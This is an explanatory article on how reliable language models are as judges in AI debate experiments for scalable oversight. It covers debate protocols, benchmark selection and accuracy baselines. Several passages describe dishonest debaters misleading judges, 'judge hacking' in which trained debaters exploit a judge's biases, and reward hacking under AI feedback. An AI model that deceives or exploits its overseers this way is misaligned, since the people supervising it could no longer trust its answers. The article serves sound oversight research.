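# How Reliable Language Models Are as Judges of AI Debates

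## What the judge does in a debate between models

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check. Two systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do, or reasons less well, reads the arguments and picks an answer. The judge can be a person, but in most recent experiments it is a language model, usually weaker than the debaters. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to keep supervision accurate as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

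Much of the training of today's AI assistants depends on human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those scores, and training pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi et al., 2023) points out that when they can't, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is. For example, a person who has to approve a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics they have never studied, can judge it by little except how convincing it looks.

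### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from the different ways a person can supervise a task. A person can demonstrate some tasks for the system to imitate. There are other tasks, such as a robot's backflip, that a person cannot perform but can recognise when they are done well. In a third kind of task, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could learn to point out such flaws, but the person may find the alleged flaw, and the reply to it, just as hard to assess. The paper proposes letting this exchange continue as a game.

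Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner as instructed, for example by choosing whoever said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each is trained to win as often as it can. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports beforehand. The debate continues until it reaches a statement the judge can assess correctly.

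A result from complexity theory suggests how much debate could extend the range of questions a weak judge can settle. Let H be a judge limited to an amount of computation polynomial in the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle questions it can answer by computing H(q). If one agent may supply a supporting argument x, the judge can also settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". If a second agent may reply with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". With enough alternating turns and perfect play by both agents, the judge can settle every problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

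Counting primes is an example of how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. They repeat this with smaller and smaller ranges until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Irving and colleagues offered all this as an analogy. Later work, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), developed the theory for debaters with limited computing power.

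With real questions and real judges, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which nobody can prove in general. If the claim holds, an agent defending a false answer keeps exposing itself to refutation, and the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical one to be tested in each setting.

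A refutation wins only if the judge recognises it as one, so a claim about how hard it is to lie in a debate is also a claim about the judge. If the judge got the last primality test wrong, the liar would win, however well Bob had played. The 2018 paper lists several reasons human judges might make such mistakes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Some arguments depend on concepts they do not have, and others require them to combine many weak pieces of evidence. The paper supposes that above some threshold of judging ability, the debaters' own ability would be the only practical limit, and it leaves open whether people are above that threshold.

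Below the threshold, training makes matters worse because the debaters learn whatever wins, including how to exploit any regular error the judge makes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) call this failure judge hacking in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), when one side used a biased argument, most of the written verdicts favored that side. That side was not necessarily wrong, but a debater trained to win would learn to exploit a tendency like this.

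### One debate from question to verdict

Most experiments since 2018 use a more rigid game than the holiday example. The researchers choose one right answer and one wrong answer and assign one to each debater, whereas in the original game the agents pick their own answers and may pick the same one. With assigned answers, one debater always argues for the wrong answer, so the researchers can count how often the judge chooses it.

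*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a full transcript of such a debate. The question is about a science-fiction story: who is Teena, and what role does she play in the first two chapters? In answer A, she joins her neighbour Eddie on a prospecting hike, where they find no radioactivity but enjoy a lunch together. In answer B, she joins Eddie on a hike and he teaches her all about isotopes. Both debaters were language models that had access to the story. The judge, here a person, had only the question, the two answers and the transcript. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations matched the story word for word.

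In the first round, debater A quoted Eddie insisting that there must be uranium nearby and, later, giving up the search and proposing sandwiches. Debater B quoted Eddie's long explanation of how scientists make elements radioactive, so both answers seemed to have support. In the second round, A replied that the explanation came from a dinner conversation after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. B maintained that the hike was also a lesson and quoted more of Eddie on uranium atoms. In the last round, A repeated the point about timing, while B changed position and argued that Teena learns from Eddie throughout the story, so one dinner conversation hardly matters. The judge correctly chose A, with 85 percent confidence, because the talk of isotopes seemed to have taken place at dinner. None of the quotations directly established when the dinner took place,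 so the judge had to weigh A's account of the order of events against a final reply in which B nearly conceded it.

The same step can go wrong. In another transcript, the question is what a character called Paul is doing in Tangier. In the story, two visitors to Earth tell each other why they are there. Paul is looking into human flesh as a source of protein, and the narrator is scouting for thrill-seeking tourists. Each debater attributed to Paul the speech that suited its side. The debater with the right answer kept repeating one quotation and never produced a line showing who was speaking. The judge chose the wrong answer with 55 percent confidence, partly because the opponent's quotation was marked as genuine, although Paul had not said it.

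In these debates the turns were simultaneous, so each debater could see only the earlier rounds while writing. With sequential turns, the second speaker reads the first speaker's new argument before answering, and gets the last word. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings and alternating speeches afterwards. They also held back each speech until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed which debater was dishonest. Their judges were people, who questioned the debaters and stated a probability for each answer after every round. The judges' score fell slightly with each further round they asked for. A model judge usually only reads the finished transcript and returns one of the two answers.

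### Consultancy, open protocols and direct answering

A judge's verdict after a debate is hard to interpret unless researchers know what the same judge would have decided without the debate. The simplest comparison is direct answering, in which the judge model sees the question and the answer options but no arguments. When the question is about a text, researchers can also test direct answering with the full text provided.

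In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer with no opponent. The judge may question it and then decides whether to believe it. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a non-expert deals with one expert who may be misleading them. Their consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time. This is unrealistic, but a comment on a later blog post explains the choice. If the consultant were right nine times out of ten, a judge could do very well by agreeing with everything it said, and researchers would learn nothing about supervision from the experiment.

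That post, Roger (2024), *Open consultancy*, argued for a different baseline. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for being convincing. If the best case for the right answer is more convincing than the best case for the wrong one, a model that maximizes its reward will pick the right answer, even if it would otherwise mislead. The argument depends on that condition, and another commenter objected that a non-expert who hears one side at a time may find a proof that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and that only comparing the two exposes the bad one. Only experiments can settle how often true answers are easier to argue for when there is no opponent.

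*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) introduced open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other has to oppose it. Letting the debater choose its answer is closer to how a developer would use debate, since a deployed model gives the answer it prefers, and the supervisor most needs to notice when that answer is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) loosened the rules further. One model proposes and defends a solution, and a critic is free to agree or disagree.

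Many machine-learning papers use "multi-agent debate" to mean a different procedure, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's reasoning, revise their answers and often choose a final answer by majority vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as collaborative reasoning, a way to get better answers from models at the time of use. The procedure may not include a judge, and its purpose does not depend on a weaker party being able to supervise a stronger one.

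### Two ways for a judge to be weaker

In the debate about Teena, the debaters could read something the judge could not. Because of this information gap, a judge as intelligent as the debaters may still be unable to answer alone. The experiment in the 2018 paper also used an information gap. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, claimed different digits, and took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a small image classifier that saw nothing else. The paper acknowledges that the experiment used debaters that know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters that think better, because few of those were available.

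With a capability gap, the judge and the debaters see the same material, but the debaters are better at the task. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the judge reads a programming competition problem and a program written by a stronger model, and must say whether the program is correct. The judge has all the information it needs but may lack the skill to see that the program fails on some unusual input, and a good critic can help by naming that input. To make sure there was a gap, the researchers had each model solve the problems alone and checked that the debater did better than the judge in every pairing. Carro and colleagues relied instead on general benchmark rankings, which are a looser check but cover more kinds of ability.

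When the text is hidden from the judge, a debate can help merely by showing the judge the decisive passage. If nothing is hidden, the arguments help only if the judge can follow and test them, which is closer to the situation the 2018 proposal addressed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues call the hidden-text limit artificial because they expect future systems to surpass people in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, as well as in what they have been able to read.

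### Why the judge is usually a model

Researchers use models as judges largely because they are cheaper and faster than people. Khan and colleagues paid for more than a thousand hours of human judging to evaluate their debates. Carro and colleagues collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from models. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used about five million calls to language models to cover nine tasks, several judges and six protocols, which would not be feasible with human judges. In studies of this kind, the model stands in for a person, so its verdicts are evidence about human oversight only to the extent that it makes the mistakes a person would make.

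A model can also serve as the actual judge when debaters are trained. Training takes a great many verdicts, and Irving and colleagues already expected most of them to come from models trained to predict human verdicts. They thought these models could be weaker than the debaters, assuming that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers now also use a model's own judgement directly as the reward, which is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

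In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play both debaters. As Alice, it solves a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticises the solution. A weaker model, which is not trained, reads both and rules eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward r is the share of rulings in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r, so if six of the eight go her way, she receives 0.75 and he receives 0.25. Small penalties for format and length also apply. The reward does not depend on the answer key, which is used only to measure training progress. An earlier experiment, in the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, based the reward on how strongly the judge model favoured one answer over the other, so a debater gained more from a confident verdict in its favour than from a narrow one.

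After training, the model can answer questions without debating, but the judge's errors still affect what it has learned. Some errors do more harm than others. Elasky and colleagues note that when a judge endorses a wrong answer, the model learns that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

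## Choosing questions and answer pairs for the test

Researchers can count a judge's errors only on questions whose answers they already know. But debate would matter most where nobody knows the answers, so researchers have to imitate that situation by keeping the answers to themselves and choosing questions the judge cannot answer well alone.

A usable question has to be hard for the judge but not too hard for the debaters. If the judge already answers most of the questions correctly, a debate can do little to improve its accuracy. In early trials by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4, without seeing any arguments, scored above 70 percent on every standard benchmark they tried. They then tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but the debaters knew too little to make a persuasive case.

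The wrong answer also has to be defensible. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, Khan and colleagues found that a model assigned the wrong option often conceded or admitted the errors in its own case. The judge's accuracy then looks high because the right answer is easy to pick without a serious attempt to mislead it. In a long story, a debater can usually find a quotation that seems to support a wrong answer, which is one reason the early debate experiments relied so heavily on reading comprehension.

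### QuALITY: stories too long to skim

The question about Teena comes from *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most of the texts are science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and many of the others are articles from the magazine *Slate*. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text, up to 6,000 words long, and wrote ten questions about it with four options each.

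Two groups of annotators then tested every question. One group read the text with no time limit. The other had 40 seconds per question to skim the text or search it for keywords, then five seconds to answer after the text disappeared from the screen. If most of the timed readers got a question wrong and the untimed readers got it right, the question went into a subset called HARD and its writer earned a bonus. About half of the final set is HARD.

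The untimed annotators also said whether the question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed, and which wrong option was the best distractor. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if more than half of the annotators agreed on the answer and a majority found it answerable and unambiguous. About 88 percent of the questions passed. As a final check, three new readers answered a sample of 367 questions. Their majority vote matched the answer key on 93.5 percent of the sample and 89.1 percent of the HARD questions.

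A HARD question is therefore one that readers usually get right when they read carefully but not when they are hurried, and a judge who never sees the text has even less to go on than a hurried reader. But a HARD question does not necessarily require the whole story. Raters judged that a reader needed a third of the text or more in only 26 percent of their ratings for HARD questions. *L-Eval* (2023), which adapted 202 QuALITY questions for testing models on long inputs, reports that extracting paragraphs is enough to solve most of them. Debates on QuALITY may therefore depend more on finding the right passage than on long chains of reasoning.

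### GPQA and BoolQ

A person can read a QuALITY story in half an hour and then no longer need the debaters. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on this research, Bowman gives this as the reason for a harder benchmark, on which even smart, careful and well-resourced judges would have to rely on the debaters. Bowman helped create both QuALITY and its successor, GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"). People with PhD-level training in biology, physics or chemistry wrote the GPQA questions. Someone else in the same subfield checked that an expert could answer them, and people from other scientific fields then tried to answer them using Google.

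According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the skilled non-experts answered 34 percent of the 448 four-option questions correctly, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, after spending more than half an hour on average with web access. Experts scored 65 percent, or 74 percent excluding cases they later recognised as faulty. A test of oversight needs this gap between experts and non-experts, but 65 percent is a low score for experts. When experts disagree with the answer key this often, a judge who rejects the official answer is not necessarily wrong. A smaller version, GPQA Diamond, reduces this problem by keeping only the 198 questions that both expert checkers got right and most non-experts got wrong.

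GPQA also comes with an expert's explanation of each correct answer, which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used to make an extractive version. The debaters see the explanation and quote from it, but the judge does not. This makes the questions much easier for the debaters, and it lets researchers compare the same questions with and without an information gap. It probably also favors the debater with the correct answer. Unlike a story, the explanation was written to show that one option is right, so the other debater has to quote from a text that supports the opponent.

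*BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) is a simpler set of 16,000 yes/no questions, most of which people had typed into Google's search engine. For each question, an annotator found a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer and marked the answer "yes" or "no". Answering often takes some inference. For example, one question is whether the sea snake is the most venomous snake, and the passage says only that the inland taipan has the most toxic venom.

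Kenton and colleagues recommend BoolQ for a first check of models and protocols because its passages are short and its questions already have two answers. However, the judge may be able to answer without the passage. In 2019, models that saw only the question did very poorly, but current language models have learned much of what is in Wikipedia. About 62 percent of the answers are also "yes", so a judge that always says "yes" scores better than chance.

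### From four options to two

In most debate experiments the debaters defend two answers, so researchers have to remove two of the wrong options from a four-option question. Khan and colleagues kept the wrong option that QuALITY's untimed annotators had rated the best distractor. Kenton and colleagues generally kept a wrong option at random, although for QuALITY they reused 400 of the questions Khan and colleagues had prepared.

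Some question sets don't come with wrong answers. For a set of school mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues had a model write 32 short programs per problem, then paired one that produced the right result with one that didn't. The wrong answers therefore contain mistakes that a model really makes. For a set of logic puzzles, they made the wrong answers mechanically, by changing "is" to "is not" and vice versa in the correct chain of reasoning.

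The choice of distractor can greatly change blind accuracy. One QuALITY question is why a character called Syme accepted a mission with Tate. The right answer is that he felt he would collect a reward along the way. The wrong options are that he needed a way back to Earth, that he respected Tate, and that he had no plan for his life. Suppose a judge who has not read the story finds the way back to Earth most likely and the reward second most likely. If the researchers pair the reward with the way back to Earth, the judge gets the question wrong. If they choose the wrong option at random, the judge sees that pair only a third of the time and otherwise gets the question right.

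Suppose that 60 percent of the questions in a set are like this one, and that in the other 40 percent the right answer looks the most likely of the four. With the most tempting distractors, the judge's blind accuracy is 40 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin. With random distractors, the same judge scores 80 percent on the same questions (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3). These proportions are invented, but the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments scored 48 percent without the story, slightly below chance.

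The example assumes that the distractor the annotators chose as best is also the wrong option the judge is most likely to pick, which is not guaranteed. The annotators often disagreed about which distractor was best. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their median agreement was 0.21 on the best distractor and 0.71 on the answer.

Khan and colleagues also filtered the questions more strictly than QuALITY's own HARD subset does. They used only the Gutenberg stories and required that:

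- every untimed annotator chose the right answer;
- fewer than half of the timed annotators did;
- every untimed annotator called the question answerable and unambiguous;
- the untimed annotators gave an average rating of at least 1.5 for the amount of text needed, on a four-step scale that starts at "a sentence or two";
- the writer's own answer matched the key.

For the experiments with human judges, they also read every question with its pair of answers and removed questions that did not work with only two options, such as those where one answer was "all of the above".

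Without such filters, ambiguous questions can lead judges to the wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly on questions from TruthfulQA, a set that tends to draw out common falsehoods. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had won by reading it in a way that suited its side. Filtering out such questions makes the error count fairer, but it also removes the kind of dispute over meaning that a supervisor would meet in practice. Judges are therefore likely to be more accurate on a filtered set than on unfiltered questions.

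The right answer should also appear first as often as it appears second. Otherwise, a judge that tends to choose the first answer will score too high or too low. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to the model judge twice, once in each order. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy and concluded that a random order, which needs half as many judgments, was enough. Both methods leave the judge's tendency unchanged but keep it from favouring the right answers overall.

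### Memorised, saturated and mislabelled questions

Hiding the text from a model achieves little if the model saw the story, or the question with its answer, during training. Pang and colleagues noted this risk in an earlier dataset based on well-known books and films, which people discuss widely online. Khan and colleagues tested for it with direct answering, since a judge that had memorised the stories should do much better than chance. A low score rules out memorisation only for the model tested. Khan and colleagues used questions from QuALITY's training and development sets, whose answers are public, so a newer judge may have seen those answers and needs its own test.

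Keeping the questions secret helps, but scores can still leak information about them. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems. Its competitions used the same 100 hidden puzzles from 2020 to 2024. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those puzzles. Each score revealed a little about which changes to a program helped, so entrants could gradually adapt their programs to puzzles they had never seen.

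A set is saturated when models answer nearly all of its questions correctly. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on GPQA when the set came out, but by 2026 Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the tasks at which leading models succeed. Saturation does the most harm when the judge and the debaters see the same material, because the debate can then make up only for the judge's lack of skill. It matters much less for QuALITY, where the judge's disadvantage is not having the story and it helps if the debaters understand the story almost perfectly.

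Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect judge. Clark and colleagues relabelled 110 BoolQ questions themselves and agreed with the original annotators on 90 percent. Six of the disagreements were ambiguous or debatable cases, and five were errors by an annotator who misunderstood the passage. In QuALITY, the writer's answer and the majority answer differ for about 4 percent of the questions collected. *L-Eval* corrected or deleted some questions with annotation errors.

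Bad labels can also distort the comparison between protocols. BigCodeBench is a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks in which automatic tests decide whether a program is correct. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who read a debate approved 90 percent of the programs that failed the tests, compared with 30 percent for judges who saw the program without a debate. The researchers traced this apparent failure of debate to faulty tests and unclear instructions. One task asked for a series covering the days from one date to another, including both. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs correctly returned ten values and the judge approved them, but the test accepted only nine.

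The approval counted as the judge's error, although the judge had read the instructions correctly. Elasky and colleagues argue that such faults affect debate more than other protocols because a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that a sound program will fail a faulty test. Their audit found at least one problem in 57 percent of the tasks, most often ambiguous instructions. Language models did most of the auditing, and some of the problems were minor, so the 57 percent is not the share of wrong labels. The audit did find nine of ten bugs that users had already reported publicly. The researchers revised 768 tasks and dropped four.

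In mathematics, a label can be correct without measuring what the judge should be checking. Elasky and colleagues tried debates on competition problems whose answer key contains only the final result. In one debate, the critic accepted a step the whole solution depended on without verifying it, and the final number happened to be correct. A judge who approved that solution would be marked right under the answer key, although a careful reader would have objected. The researchers left such problems out of their main experiments.

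### What CodeContests+ and ARC-AGI-2 test

Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks, found most of them saturated or badly labelled, and chose two of the hardest that remained. One is CodeContests+, a collection of problems from programming competitions. A program counts as correct if it gives the right output for every hidden test input. Competition websites do not publish their tests, so the older CodeContests set used new ones made by altering existing inputs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, found that only 67.1 percent of the older set's test cases were valid. If a problem specifies a network without loops, a test input that contains a loop can make a correct program fail. Other tests were too easy to expose programs that were wrong only in rare cases or too slow on large inputs.

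Wang and colleagues used two language-model agents to replace the tests. One wrote a program to generate inputs, including cases that contestants were likely to get wrong. The other wrote a program to check every input against the limits in the problem statement, and the first agent revised its program when the check failed. The researchers also removed unsuitable problems, cutting the set from 13,610 to 11,690. On 1.72 million real submissions with known results, the new tests separated right programs from wrong ones more accurately than the old tests. Elasky and colleagues used 976 of the problems. To judge one of these debates well, a model has to follow an algorithm and recognise an input on which the algorithm fails.

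The other set is ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the 2019 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every cell matches. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, but they often combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, rescale the coloured shapes and fit each into the hole of the same shape. Each puzzle in the evaluation sets was solved by at least two members of the public. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the 2019 puzzles. A judge has little need to recall facts here, but has to check a proposed rule against the examples.

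Neither set needs distractors, because the stronger model proposes its own solutions and its incorrect solutions serve as the wrong answers. These are the errors a supervisor would face in practice, but right and wrong answers no longer come in equal numbers. The strongest programming model in the study solved about 74 percent of the problems alone, so a judge that approved everything it proposed could be right nearly three quarters of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored the judges separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores.

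Even with better tests, a model may have memorised solutions to the programming problems, which come from public contests. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are newer, but models have improved at them quickly. The best model that Chollet and colleagues listed in May 2025 solved 3 percent of them. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments a year later, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent as a debater, while Gemini 3 Flash, the judge paired with it, solved 12.5 percent.

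## Measuring the judge alone, with and without the text

If a judge picks the right answer in 76 percent of debates, that figure alone doesn't show how much the debates helped. Researchers therefore compare it with the same judge's accuracy when it answers without a debate. Blind accuracy is its score when it sees only the question and options, and full-text accuracy is its score when it also sees the whole source text. A debate is useful only if it raises the judge's accuracy above the blind score, and full-text accuracy shows roughly how well the judge could do with all the evidence.

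### Four direct answers per question

For the question about Teena, a researcher would give the judge model the question and the two answers, labelled A and B, and ask it to choose one by letter. The researcher would then swap the answers and ask again, so that a preference for one position cannot raise the average. Next, the researcher would make both requests again with the story in the prompt. If the model's answers vary between runs, the researcher would repeat each request and average the results for that question.

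These calls take little compute compared with a debate. The strongest debaters in the experiments by Khan and colleagues wrote 16 candidate arguments for every turn, so a three-round debate required 96. Testing the judge alone first makes sense because the two scores show whether a debate could make a measurable difference.

General knowledge or clues in the wording of the options, like memorisation, can raise blind accuracy well above chance. This is common in question sets about documents. *100-LongBench* (2025) gives examples of models answering such questions correctly with no document in the prompt. *OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine, flags 1,601 questions as solvable without the source and another 1,665 as dependent on it. Every model tested scored 27 to 40 points higher on the first group, so an average over the whole set would combine results from two quite different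 tests.

A model that has memorised a story is more likely to recall it if the blind question gives the book's title, author and year than if it only asks about somebody called Teena. The sample questions in the QuALITY prompt used in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) begin with those details. For a debate experiment, the blind prompt should contain whatever the judge will know about the text during the debate.

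If a judge's full-text accuracy is low, it cannot find the answer even with all the evidence, and its errors after a debate may have little to do with the debaters. Kenton and colleagues found a different problem in Gemma7B, the weakest of their four judges. It answered more accurately with the article than without it, but it did no better after reading a debate than when answering blind. Blind accuracy alone would not have shown that Gemma7B could make some use of the text but not of arguments about it.

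The judge should also get similar instructions in every condition. In *LongSocialBench* (2026), asking models to reason step by step about online discussion threads raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 51.3 to 61.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.7's from 60.0 to 66.7 percent. If a judge reasoned at length after debates but not when answering directly, a gain of that size could be mistaken for an effect of debate. For tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues used a stricter baseline, the best score a single model reached with any of several prompting methods.

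In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each judge chose an answer and gave a confidence rating before reading the debate, then chose again afterward. This compares the same judge's answers to the same question before and after the debate, although a person who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

### The first scores on QuALITY and related sets

On Khan and colleagues' two-option QuALITY questions, GPT-4-Turbo was 48 percent accurate without the story and 92.5 percent accurate with it, a gap of 44.5 points that a debate could close.

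Khan and colleagues' human judges scored 60 percent without the text. The researchers did not test people with the text, so they used the 89 percent that QuALITY's annotators had reached on the HARD subset. They called this a lower bound because their own filter was stricter. The annotators also chose among four options, which is another reason to expect a higher score with only two.

Kenton and colleagues ran both tests on QuALITY, BoolQ and their extractive version of GPQA. All four judges did best when they read the article themselves, better than after a debate or a consultancy. Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest of the four, answered 88 percent of the questions correctly with the article.

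When nothing is hidden from the judge, there is no separate full-text accuracy to measure. On its own, Gemini Pro 1.5 correctly answered 84 percent of the questions in Kenton and colleagues' text-only sets of this kind. The natural upper reference is then the debaters' accuracy when they answer alone. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) state a theorem to this effect in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. If consulting two advisers sometimes raises a judge's accuracy and never lowers it, whatever form the discussion takes, at least one adviser must be more capable than the judge.

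### Two options and four options

A score of 50 percent is pure guessing with two options but well above chance with four. One way to compare such scores is to suppose that the model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. If a guess succeeds with probability c, the model's accuracy is k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives

k = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c).

*CLADE* (2026) applies this correction to a small model that picked the right disease from five options 25.1 percent of the time. Chance is 20 percent, so by this estimate the model answered about 6 percent of the questions without guessing.

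The formula also converts scores from one format to the other. GPT-4's 39 percent on four-option GPQA gives k = 0.19. With two options, the same model would score about 59 percent (0.19 + 0.81 × 0.5). The raw scores would differ by 20 points even though the model's knowledge had not changed.

The conversion is only approximate because models do not guess at random. Tempting wrong answers can push a judge's score below chance, which makes k negative. A model can also rule out two options and be uncertain between the others. Measuring the judge again in the format of the debate is safer than converting an old score.

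The number of options can differ between the baseline and the debate. In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, the judge chooses among all the candidate answers when working alone, but the two advisers defend only two of them, one of which is always correct. On four-option questions, a judge that guessed at random would get a quarter right alone and half right after the discussion, even if it understood none of the discussion. A fair baseline would offer the judge the same two answers without the discussion.

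### What models from 2025 and 2026 score

Models now read QuALITY stories about as well as the benchmark can measure. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) gave GPT-4o the whole text for each of the 2,086 four-option questions in the development set, and it answered 91.2 percent correctly. That is close to the 93.5 percent that human readers reached by majority vote in Pang and colleagues' final check. A better reader could therefore gain only a few points, and some of those would depend on disputed answers.

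Debate can still improve a judge's accuracy on QuALITY substantially as long as the judge's blind accuracy is low. On questions that draw on general knowledge, blind accuracy is already high. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Before any debate, GPT-5.2 chose the true statement 84.9 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 85.3 percent of the time, so a perfect debate could add only about 15 points. Debate could add more on *ORQA* (2026), a set of 480 six-option questions about professional work. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score without tools, at 62.4 percent, and leading models reached about 78 to 80 percent with web search.

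The strongest models have little room left to improve on GPQA, but small models still score poorly. *T5Gemma 2* (2025) reports GPQA Diamond scores for several small models in Google's Gemma family, and most are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Gemma 3 with four billion parameters scored 24.7 percent, and the best model scored 33.3 percent. The one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 14.1 percent, which is too low to be explained by random guessing, so it may often have failed to give a valid answer. Pairing a judge of this size with a leading model creates a wide capability gap, but the judge may be unable to follow the arguments.

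| Questions | Options | Model | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard QuALITY, Khan and colleagues | 2 | GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 92.5% |
| Science and technology statements, Carro and colleagues | 2 | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | no text |
| QuALITY development set, Laitenberger and colleagues | 4 | GPT-4o | not measured | 91.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, *T5Gemma 2* | 4 | Gemma 3 4B | 24.7% | no text |
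| Professional work, *ORQA* | 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4% | about 78–80% (leading models, web search) |

Models still make many mistakes when reading longer documents. On the mixed tasks of *LongBench Pro* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.4 out of 100, GPT-5 72.6 and Claude 4 Sonnet 69.9. GPT-5's score fell from 85 on the easy tasks to 48 on the hardest. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the average accuracy of 11 models dropped by 23.9 points when the material grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). QuALITY stories are much shorter, at roughly 7,000 tokens.

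A judge can do better with a few well-chosen pages of a very long document than with all of it, so full-text accuracy is not a reliable upper limit for such documents. *VELD-QA* (2026) tested nine models on long documents with charts and other visual material. Only GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did clearly better with every page than with three pages picked by a search tool. Even the best results with every page were 2.3 to 4.8 points below models' scores when given exactly the pages containing the evidence. Debaters who quoted the right pages could, in principle, raise a judge's accuracy above its full-text level.

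### Gap recovered

The two scores turn the result of a debate into a fraction of what was possible. Let b be blind accuracy, f full-text accuracy and a the judge's accuracy after the debate. Suppose the debate is as good as reading the text on a share g of the questions and useless on the rest. Then a = gf + (1 − g)b, and solving for g gives the gap recovered:

g = (a − b) / (f − b).

This is the guessing correction with b in place of chance and f in place of a perfect score. Khan and colleagues took the measure from earlier research on training strong models with weak supervision, where it is called "performance gap recovered". In their main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75.6 percent after debates, so g = (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48) = 0.62. They report about 60 percent on a larger set of questions.

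A value of 0 means the judge did no better with the debate than alone without the text, and 1 means it did as well as it did alone with the text. The value is negative if the debate misled the judge. It can exceed 1 because the debaters found evidence the judge would have missed or because of chance variation in the scores.

The fraction of the gap recovered is only as accurate as the two reference scores. Human judges reached 88 percent accuracy after debates. That recovers 97 percent of the gap if full-text accuracy is taken to be 89 percent, but 74 percent if people with the text would have scored 98 percent on those questions.

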